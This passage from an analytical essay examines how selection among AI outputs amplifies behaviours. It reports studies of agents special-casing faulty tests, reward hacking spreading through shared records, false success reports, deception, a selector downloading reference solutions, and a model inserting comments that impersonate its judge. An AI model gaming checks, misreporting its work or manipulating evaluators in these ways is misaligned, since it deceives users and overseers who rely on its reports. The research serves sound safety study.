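Selection for persuasion has also affected real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with models that tried to change their political opinions. In some conditions, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points, and conversations contained about one more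 factual claim. The gain was smaller with leading commercial models, perhaps because the replies to choose from varied less.

Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This pattern covers prompting and training as well as selection, and the models were instructed to persuade, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing among replies. Still, the reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so a false claim could be selected if it seemed persuasive, whether or not the model that wrote it had any indication that it was false.

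### Agents that cheat on their tasks

The best direct test of shortcuts in agents found no increase under selection. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, agents worked on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, and a stronger model chose which one to carry out. A judging agent then examined every successful attempt for cheating, with access to the tests and the reference solutions:

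| Actions proposed per turn | Successful attempts | Flagged as cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no selection) | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Four | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Eight | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

The judge flagged 17 of 2,300 attempts, including 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). These counts are too small to rule out a moderate effect of selection. If attempts were independent, the true rate with selection could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the baseline rate to slightly more than twice it. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

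The result also depends on what information the selector received. It was given the task, the earlier commands with their output, and the proposed actions, but not the reasoning behind the proposals. Its instructions were to choose the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to mark down premature submissions. It did not receive the results of the hidden tests, and no proposed action ran before the choice, so it could not choose an action for passing the tests.

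This matters for the second premise, that candidates with the behaviour win more often. In the shop's case, special-cased programs win because the score is the test result. In the terminal study, a cheat had to look like genuine progress to a strong model that could read the command in order to be selected. Cheats had many opportunities to appear, since an attempt with eight proposals per turn involved roughly 280 candidate actions, compared with about 70 without selection. The study is therefore some evidence that this kind of selector doesn't favour cheating. It is much weaker evidence about systems that select on test results, such as the search for GPU kernels.

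In one attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. When the selector is a language model, a knowing shortcut may start in its reasoning, so monitoring only the model that proposes actions could miss it.

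The same study includes a rare measurement of misleading reports with and without selection. A model read 360 attempts at 36 difficult tasks and flagged those that claimed more than the agent's checks had shown. For the smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, it flagged 69% of attempts without selection, 56% with four proposals per turn and 50% with eight. The reduction with eight was statistically significant. For the larger agent, K2-Horizon-375B, the share showed no clear change, at 28% without selection and about 30% with it. Selecting for visible progress seems to have made the smaller agent's reports more accurate. Part of the reason may be that this agent tested its work more thoroughly, so fewer of its claims were unsupported.

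### Deliberate deception

There is almost no direct evidence on whether selection amplifies deliberate deception. A test would have to establish that a model had the correct information, count how often its single outputs contradicted that information, and repeat the count for outputs chosen by a selector. Recent studies of deception by agents cover only the first two steps. *AgentDecept* (2026) compared nine models in single runs under pressure and found large differences in how often a judging model rated their behaviour as deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when told to than when they only had an incentive to. Neither result shows whether a selector would choose deceptive runs over honest ones.

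The odds rule for filters shows how selection can make false claims of success common. Suppose an agent completes a task in 5% of runs, falsely claims to have completed it in 2%, and admits failure in the remaining 93%. If a system returns only runs that claim success, 29% of the runs it returns will contain a false claim. If the agent completes the task in only 0.5% of runs and still makes false claims in 2%, that share rises to 80%. The filter discards every admission of failure, so the agent's honesty in most runs does little to protect the user.

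*AgentDecept* suggests that models with high rates of deception may be quicker to present incomplete work as a definite success, which is the kind of output such a filter would keep. A judge could reject many of these claims if it checked them against the commands and their output. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, deception was detected less often as the level of trust in the scenario rose.

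## Calls that share errors or learn from one another

The formulas for filters and best-of-n treat the calls on a task as independent draws with a single base rate. Separate calls with the same prompt usually behave this way on any one task. But across many tasks, the base rate can vary so much that almost no task has a rate close to the average. Judges can share errors, so a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes. In some systems, later calls take the output of earlier calls as input, which can change the base rate.

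### One average, many base rates

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time (1 − 0.73<sup>10</sup>). Iyengar instead used the measured solve rates of 128 individual problems and got 61%.

Most of the gap comes from 44 problems that the model almost never solves. To produce the overall average, the model must solve the other 84 at an average rate of about 41%, and ten attempts at that rate nearly always include a correct one. If the model never solved the 44 and solved each of the other 84 at the same rate, coverage would be about 65%. Differences in the solve rate among the 84 explain the rest of the gap. With thousands of attempts per problem, coverage reached 98%, so the model has at least a small chance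 of solving each of nearly all the 44 problems.

For a given average base rate, variation between tasks always lowers the average ceiling, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With ten candidates, raising a task's base rate from 0 to 10% raises its ceiling from 0 to 65%, while raising the rate from 50% to 60% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. When a few tasks have most of the cases, most of those cases are surplus, because selection needs only one among the ten candidates.

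Compare a cheat that appears in 1% of calls on every task with one that appears in 20% of calls on one task in 20 and in one call in 100,000 on the rest. Both have an average base rate of 1%. If cheats always outrank other candidates, best-of-n returns them this often:

| n | Same rate on every task | Affected tasks (1 in 20) | Other tasks | Average of affected and other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
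| 1 | 1% | 20% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 5.9% |

When the cheat is concentrated in one task out of 20, it stays rare on the rest even with 1,000 candidates. On the affected tasks, ten candidates are enough to make it the usual output. Cheats make up only about 5% of outputs overall, but a person whose work consists of affected tasks will receive one nearly every time.

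Repeated calls on the same task can distinguish these cases. If every task has the same rate, two calls will both cheat on about one task in 10,000. If the cheating is concentrated in some tasks, they will both cheat on about one task in 500. A single call on each of 1,000 tasks can't distinguish the cases, because it gives about ten cheats either way.

Concentration also lowers the average share under a filter, as long as the pass ratio is above one and the same on every task. If the ratio varies, concentrating the behaviour on the tasks where it is highest can raise the average share. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with honest attempts passing 50% of the time, and half are hard, with honest attempts passing 0.1% of the time. A cheat that always passes and appears in 0.1% of calls on every task makes up 0.2% of accepted outputs on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, an average of 25%.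 If the same number of cheats all occur on hard tasks, the average rises to 33%. A model that tends to cheat when it is stuck would concentrate its cheats on hard tasks in this way.

Different models can still fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from a different company, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. Both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 predicted by a forecast that treated their failures as independent. A second model helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails after all its attempts. Even a large group of systems can share failures. Of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

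These measurements cover correct solutions. The same arithmetic applies to cheats, but their base rates may vary differently between tasks, so a developer would have to measure that variation separately.

### Voting favours whatever is common

Best-of-n needs only one high-scoring candidate to return a behaviour. Majority voting needs many candidates that agree. Suppose that all candidates with the behaviour give one answer and all the others give another. With three candidates, the behaviour wins if two or three of them show it, which has probability

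3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>3</sup>

At a base rate of 2%, this is 0.12%, so the vote makes the behaviour about 17 times rarer. At a base rate of 60%, it is 65%. Larger votes strengthen both tendencies:

| Base rate | Vote among 3 | Vote among 11 | Vote among 101 | Ceiling for best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% | over 99.9% |
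| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes a behaviour rarer if its base rate is below one half and more common if its base rate is above one half. Best-of-n can make it more common in either case, if outputs that show the behaviour score higher.

The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, the behaviour only has to produce the largest group of matching answers. If 30% of calls give the same wrong answer, 25% give the right one and the rest scatter over many others, a large vote will almost always return the wrong answer. A stock reply may have an advantage because every copy counts towards the same group, while careful answers may differ from one another.

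With enough votes, the system almost always returns the model's most common answer to each problem. Voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH problems from 27% to about 43%, where it levelled off. The model could produce a correct answer to nearly every problem, but on more than half of them a wrong answer was more common.

In the example of the concentrated cheat, a vote among 11 candidates would cut the cheat's share on the affected tasks from 20% to about 1% if the honest candidates agreed with one another. If the model cheated on 60% of calls for those tasks, the vote would raise the cheat's share to 75%. Replacing best-of-n with voting therefore protects well against behaviours that are rare on every task, but not against those that are common on a few tasks, even if their average rate across all tasks is low.

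### Panels of judges

A system can also take a vote among judges, accepting a candidate only if most of them approve it. This reduces errors if the judges make mistakes on different candidates, but they often make mistakes on the same ones.

Iyengar examined how eight language-model judges graded Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If all eight had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. But this happened for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

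To analyse such panels, Iyengar gives each candidate its own probability q of convincing a randomly chosen judge. A majority vote over several judge calls almost always rejects a candidate whose q is well below one half and accepts one whose q is well above it. If the judges always agreed, q would be either 0 or 1 for each candidate, and extra calls would change nothing.

Whether the extra calls help depends on their effect on correct and wrong candidates together. Let T<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of correct candidates that a majority of k calls accepts, and F<sub>k</sub> the fraction of wrong ones. If p is the probability that a single candidate is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

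p·T<sub>k</sub> / (p·T<sub>k</sub> + (1 − p)·F<sub>k</sub>)

This is the precision that the system approaches when it has enough candidates. Using k calls instead of one lowers it exactly when

F<sub>k</sub> / F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub> / T<sub>1</sub>

Extra calls do harm if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This follows from the odds rule, because such calls raise the pass ratio of wrong candidates. A panel can accept more wrong candidates than a single judge and still be an improvement if its acceptance rate for correct candidates rises by a larger factor.

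The results differed between the two benchmarks that Iyengar studied:

| Nine judge calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 1.05 times | 0.75 times |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 1.03 times | 1.07 times |
| Effect on the limit of precision | Lower on 61% of tasks | Higher on 86% of tasks |
| Change in correct answers returned | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

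On GPQA, the gain was 1.2 percentage points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, the majority rule helped the wrong answers that fooled most judges as much as it helped the correct ones, so eight extra calls per candidate made almost no difference. Even on GPQA, making nine judge calls per candidate was not the best use of a fixed compute budget if each call took as much compute as generating a new candidate.

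Averaging over tasks also made Iyengar's forecasts of the GPQA gains two to three times too large. The forecasts assumed that the judges were equally accurate on every task, but their accuracy varied with the task's difficulty. A forecast that kept each task's candidates and verdicts together was accurate to within 0.2 points.

Whether a panel catches an unwanted behaviour depends mainly on the fraction of judges it fools. A panel will remove a false claim of success that convinces two judges in ten, but it will pass almost every one that convinces eight in ten. The remaining errors are mostly ones the judges share, so adding more judges of the same kind can't expose them.

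### Accepted work in a shared record

In all of these cases, one call could resemble another without influencing it. But many systems now run teams of agents that read and build on one another's work, so a behaviour can become more common in individual calls without any change to the weights.

The clearest evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special-casing and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could follow the rules and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat and pass.

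Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of four or 16 that worked on each problem for three rounds. After each round, every agent could open a record of its teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

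That comparison alone could mislead, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and both the first cheat and the later ones would tend to occur on those problems. Other experiments ruled this out by planting the record. With no cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. With one accepted cheat there, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86%.

The 44% was far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, so describing the selector was enough to make the behaviour it favoured more common. Lone agents who read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

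Sharing also makes a rare first case matter more. Suppose that 16 agents work on a problem, that each has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and that the system accepts every cheat. At least one agent will cheat in that round 69% of the time. If 94% of agents cheat in the second round after a cheat has been accepted, and 4% do so when there was none, about two thirds of all second-round submissions will be cheats. With four agents, the figure would be about a quarter. These numbers assume that all problems are alike, but they show why the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one agent cheats, even if no selector discards the honest submissions.

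Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection, because the other agents could still read them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the rate of cheating from 96% to 68%. A filter can therefore keep a cheat out of the final output while other agents still learn the method from rejected candidates.

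An example of cheating might spread for at least two reasons. It may suggest that cheating is allowed, and it may show how to do it. The suggestion of permission seems to matter, because the same cheat spread more when the record labelled it as accepted, and the sentence about acceptance had an effect even without an example. Showing the method seems to matter too, because most agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, and removing the labels while keeping that sentence reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents.

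A single agent can be influenced in the same way by what it takes to be its own work. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. In the searches for GPU kernels described earlier, every prompt contained the best kernel so far. Once a specialised kernel had won a round, later calls may have produced similar ones more often because they had it as an example. If so, selection and imitation both contributed to the result, and we can't tell from the final kernels alone how much each did.

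Seeing other agents cheat has little effect where the task gives no opportunity to cheat or the model has no tendency to. In networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. On one problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those without one 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

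Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Messages from honest agents also reduced cheating, especially early ones. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record already marked it as accepted.

The experiments probably show the effect at close to full strength. Every problem contained a faulty test, so honest code could never be accepted, and a record of accepted work contained only cheats. On ordinary tasks, honest solutions would also pass and appear in the record. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how a cheat spreads than of how often one would start to spread in a working system.

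Agents could also carry the habit to a new problem. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the influence, even when the notes were passed on.

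### Prompts and training data that carry a behaviour forward

A developer can make such an influence permanent by writing it into the prompt. A judge approved Wahi's revised prompt, described earlier, because it used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

This is also selection, but among prompts rather than answers. A search that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest approval rate favours instructions that exploit the judge. Every call then uses the winning prompt, so the behaviour can appear without any selection among outputs. Unlike a misleading answer from best-of-n, which affects one request, a misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later request to which it applies.

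People can read prompts, compare versions and restore an old one, but Wahi warns that the effect of a small change in wording can be hard to foresee. In another incident Wahi describes, faulty labels led a prompt-optimisation process to remove correct compliance rules. Both incidents are single cases from practice rather than controlled experiments, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

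Training on selected outputs stores their features in the weights. A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini found that training can make cheating more common even if developers first remove all the cheats. Researchers gave the model coding problems with an incorrect test and a prompt that encouraged special-casing, which the model did in 28% of its answers. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats and inspected the examples by hand.

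They then trained the model on these honest examples but deleted the encouragement from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than it had before training. When they left the encouragement in the training prompt, training on the same answers made the model cheat less often.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before each answer, since the filter had checked only whether the final code cheated. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in about a third, and noted that a test was wrong in a fifth. With the encouragement removed from the prompt, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked to, and on new problems that thinking sometimes led it to cheat. Selecting honest answers had also selected this reasoning, as happened with the other unscored traits discussed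 earlier. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by training a model on the answers without the reasoning.

The result also depended on how often a model cheated before training. The same examples raised the rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, training without the encouragement still led to more cheating than training with it. The researchers found the effect in only one kind of coding task and did not think it explained why leading models cheated at the time. Still, a clean set of selected answers does not guarantee a lower base rate, which is a reason to check a model again after training.

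### Selection repeated during training

When a system selects from a fixed model, every request starts from the same base rate. If developers train the model on the selected outputs and then repeat the process, each round starts where the last one ended. Suppose that training reproduces the mix of accepted outputs exactly and that the pass ratio stays at r. After t rounds, the odds of the behaviour are

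p / (1 − p) × r<sup>t</sup>

A behaviour with a base rate of 0.1% and a pass ratio of 2 makes up 0.2% of accepted outputs after one round. It reaches 3% after five rounds, 51% after ten and 97% after 15. A slight advantage that hardly matters when selecting from a fixed model can therefore make a rare behaviour the usual output in training.

However, the pass ratio probably won't stay constant. If a cheat always passes and honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. As training improves the honest attempts, the ratio falls towards one and the cheat loses its advantage. Whether the cheat becomes dominant depends on whether its share grows faster than the success rate of honest attempts.

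Researchers have begun to model this competition in reinforcement learning. They start from the behavioural selection model, the idea that a pattern of reasoning spreads in training if it leads to behaviour that earns reward. How common the pattern is at the start also matters, because training can't reinforce what the AI never tries. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations for reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the result.

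Reward-seeking is different from evaluator gaming, because a model can seek reward while behaving as its developers intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that considers hard-coding the test answers but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

In *Physics of RL*, each attempt either includes reward-seeking reasoning or relies on methods specific to the task. Both improve with practice, and practice on one kind of task can carry over to others. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if it is more successful from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. More varied training favours reward-seeking if it has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific methods. Reward-seeking needs more variety to become dominant if it is rarer at first.

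The formulas for a fixed model leave out this effect. Best-of-n treats each task separately, so winning on one task does not make a behaviour more common on the next. In training, a behaviour that wins on some tasks can become more common on all of them, including those where it has no advantage. The conclusion about variety rests on simplifying assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. For example, the post assumes that getting better at a task by specific methods does not make the reward-seeking attempts any better at it.

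Researchers have only started to measure selection pressures in training. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to training, gives the total change in a trait at each step, but developers also need to know which features of training caused that change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying these pressures, and tests it on several models and training set-ups.

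Evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed so far. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worked with OpenAI and found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The researchers took versions of a model from different stages of training and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority wanted another. They then measured which one the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test with the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

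## Whether useful and safe behaviours can be amplified too

The formulas for filters and best-of-n apply equally to good and bad behaviours, and the shop's filter amplified full repairs as much as special-cased programs. If developers could make selection favour good behaviours, it would amplify them just as strongly. They have come closest to this with correct answers to hard problems.

### Rare correct answers

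In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 MATH problems 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, was 82.9% with 100 answers per problem and 98.4%, or all but two problems, with 10,000.

Picking out the correct answers was much harder. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When the number of answers increased from 100 to 10,000, the most any of these methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

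A perfect checker, which accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, would close this gap, because the chance of returning a correct answer would then equal coverage. With the same component model, the system would solve 98% of the problems instead of the roughly 43% that Iyengar found for voting.

A checker can make a rare correct answer the usual output only if it accepts wrong answers much less often than the model produces correct ones. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Even if the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

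Stroebl and colleagues point out that rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the system can keep drawing new answers. A checker that rejects nine correct answers in ten but never accepts a wrong one needs ten times as many candidates, though every answer it returns is correct.

The rare correct answers would be less useful if they were lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found more than 90% of it sound. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases and faulty in one. The other three answers matched an incorrect reference answer. Lucky guesses may be more common on the harder MATH problems. A checker that also examined the reasoning would reject lucky guesses, so it might solve fewer than 98%.

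Brown and colleagues also report that the share of real software issues solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same tests were used to select attempts and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed the tests would count as correct. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results, so a program could pass by luck given enough attempts. The results were similar when these issues were excluded.

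### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics has a nearly perfect checker. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written is true, unless Lean itself has a fault.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Lean proofs in *Pythagoras-Prover*. They tested the models with several independent attempts at each theorem, and counted a theorem as proved if Lean accepted at least one. With 32 attempts per theorem, their 4-billion-parameter model proved 86.1% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times as large, proved 82.4% with the same number of attempts.

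A model that proves a theorem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of proving it at least once in 32 attempts. Selection discards the wrong proofs, so they never reach the user, however many the model writes. The same mechanism makes a rare cheat the usual output when the cheat always passes and honest attempts don't.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how one team handled this for a long formal proof written with AI help. Automatic checks confirmed that the proof had no unfinished steps and used only standard axioms. The team and an author of the original mathematical paper then read the main theorem and its definitions to rule out weakened conclusions or extra assumptions.

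This reading becomes more important if a system also translates the theorem into Lean and keeps any translation it can prove. Suppose 5% of translations accidentally make the theorem trivial, and the model proves all of these but only 1% of the faithful ones. By the odds rule, 84% of the accepted proofs will be valid proofs of a trivial version instead of the intended theorem.

### Why both the average and the spread matter

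Many useful outputs vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. The best score in a large pool of such outputs depends on the average score and on how widely the scores vary. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these two quantities to compare three ways of running 100 agents: separately, as one team, or as ten teams of ten. Members of a team shared a forum for notes and results. In each case the system kept the best solution, and most runs lasted 12 hours.

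With the model Qwen3.8-27B, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Two of the tasks show how the averages and spreads differed:

| Task and type of draw | Average score | Standard deviation | Best result with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph, single agent | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.5 |
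| Classifying nodes in a graph, team of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 95.1 |
| Completing Lean proofs, single agent | 3.5 | 4.5 | 19.0 |
| Completing Lean proofs, team of ten | 23.2 | 15.7 | 54.8 |

If scores are normally distributed with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N draws is

μ + σ·a<sub>N</sub>

Here a<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Grouping 100 agents into ten teams gives ten draws instead of 100, which lowers the expected best result by about one standard deviation if the spreads are equal. On the graph task, a team's average was 2.3 standard deviations above a single agent's, which more than made up for that loss. A single team of 100 provides only one draw, so it gains nothing from the spread.

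The formula is only a rough guide, because many of the scores were far from normally distributed. It correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the estimate for the best of 10 teams is based on little data. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams led at every budget on only 3 of 8 tasks.

Teams succeeded partly by copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Vaid's agents copied accepted cheats in a similar way, so a shared record can spread both good and bad methods.

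On two of the tasks, both involving GPU kernels, Wang and colleagues excluded runs that had found a known way to exploit the score. That makes sense when measuring useful work, but a system that didn't recognise the exploit would keep those runs in the pool and might return one if it scored highest.

### What a good behaviour needs

Correct proofs are easy to amplify because the component model sometimes produces them, the checker can detect what makes them good, the score rewards that quality, and one good proof is enough. Many other desirable behaviours fail at least one of these four conditions.

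A useful behaviour may not appear even in a very large pool of samples. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family on competition programming problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of such problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

Honesty often meets the first condition but meets the next two less easily. A true report that all tests passed can be identical to a false one, so the evaluator can tell them apart only with a record of what the agent did. Even then, a score that rewards success will rank an honest admission of failure low. One honest report may also not be enough, as in the sleep supplement example.

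Restraint means not taking a harmful or forbidden step, even when it would help with the task. It may be common in single calls, but it is hard to see in the result, because a repair that leaves an access check alone looks like any other repair. Restraint also fails the fourth condition if agents can do harm while they work. If 1% of runs delete customer records and the system makes 100 runs on the live database, there is a 63% chance that at least one run deletes records. Even if the selector always returns a restrained run, the records are still deleted. Selection helps with restraint only if the rejected runs have no lasting effects, for example because each agent works on its own copy of the database.

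Selection can make a system reliable if it has a good checker, even though reliability is a property of many outputs and can't be seen in a single candidate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step job correctly only 12% of the time. If it makes three attempts at each step and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one, the success rate for the whole job rises to 98%.

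Without such a checker, best-of-n can favour an erratic method over a dependable one. If one method scores 60 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the first is usually better on a single try, but the second has the higher expected best score from six tries on. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.6-sol, which scored high but varied little. On the Lean task, a single GPT-5.6-sol run beat a single Qwen team on average. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol runs, the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five runs. A wide spread is an advantage if only the best result matters and the score is accurate. If the score is faulty, a wide spread also creates more chances for a wrong result to be selected.

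### An honest report on an impossible task

Some tasks have no solution, such as Vaid's programming problems with a test that every correct program failed. Suppose that on such a task, 99% of candidates honestly report failure and score 0, while 1% fake a pass and score 1. Someone who tested single calls would find the model honest 99% of the time. But best-of-100 would return a fake whenever at least one of the 100 candidates was fake, which would happen 63% of the time. A filter that returns only passing candidates would return only fakes.

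Changing the score changes the result:

| How the score treats the candidates | Fakes returned, n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes score above honest reports | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same, but an audit catches 90% of fakes and ranks them last | 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Honest reports score above fakes | 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The audit in the second row helps, but drawing ten times as many candidates cancels its benefit. In the third row, the system returns a fake only if every candidate is fake, so honest results are even more common than in single calls.

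The score in the third row causes a problem because the system must also use it on tasks that do have a solution. If the system can't distinguish a fake pass from a real one, any score that ranks reports of failure above fakes also ranks them above real solutions. On a task that 60% of candidates solve and 2% wrongly call impossible, best-of-100 would return a false report of impossibility 87% of the time, even though the score was meant to reward honesty.

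Scoring honest reports below a pass but above a visible failure doesn't solve this. The system then selects a clear admission over broken code, but still selects an undetected fake over both. The evaluator has to check the report, for instance by asking which test is faulty and confirming that it is. Selection then favours the reasons for giving up that the evaluator finds most convincing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a model trained to win a weaker model's approval for its solutions to mathematics problems. One of the habits that earned high reward despite wrong answers was declaring a problem flawed.

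The other candidates in the pool give some evidence about whether a pass is real, but it can be ambiguous. A pool with 99 reports of failure and one pass might come from an impossible task with one fake solution, or from a very hard task with one real solution. Best-of-n returns the pass in both cases and a majority vote returns a report of failure in both, so only a better check can tell the two cases apart.

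### Adding safety to the score

Developers choose the score, so if selection favours unsafe shortcuts because the score measures only task performance, they can add a measure of safety. The usual reply is that selection will then favour outputs that look safe to the evaluator, whether or not they are safe.

Both sides are partly right, because how much a safety check helps depends on how the system chooses among the outputs that pass it. For example, a model might produce unsafe outputs 10% of the time, and a check might catch 95% of them without rejecting any safe ones. If the system returns a random accepted output, it will be unsafe about 0.6% of the time. If the system instead returns the best-performing accepted output, and unsafe shortcuts always perform best, it will return an unsafe output 39% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 1,000. Without the check, it would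 almost always return one even with 100 candidates. The check is therefore valuable except with very large pools, but its 95% detection rate is a poor guide to the system's safety.

Developers could also select the output with the highest safety score. This works as long as the outputs with the highest scores are safer than the rest. An imprecise score can be good enough, as the winner's curse example showed. The danger is that an output could get a top score by influencing the evaluator.

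Kenton and colleagues observed this with correctness, as the judging model's approval rose during training while accuracy fell. The trained model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training had made these comments common in single outputs. A selector using the same judge could also favour them, but only if the component model already wrote them occasionally.

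Selection made Khattar and colleagues' robot safer on average, but more dangerous on some tasks as the pool of candidates grew. Developers therefore need to measure whether a safety score helps at the pool size their system will use.

### When selecting for persuasion favours the truth

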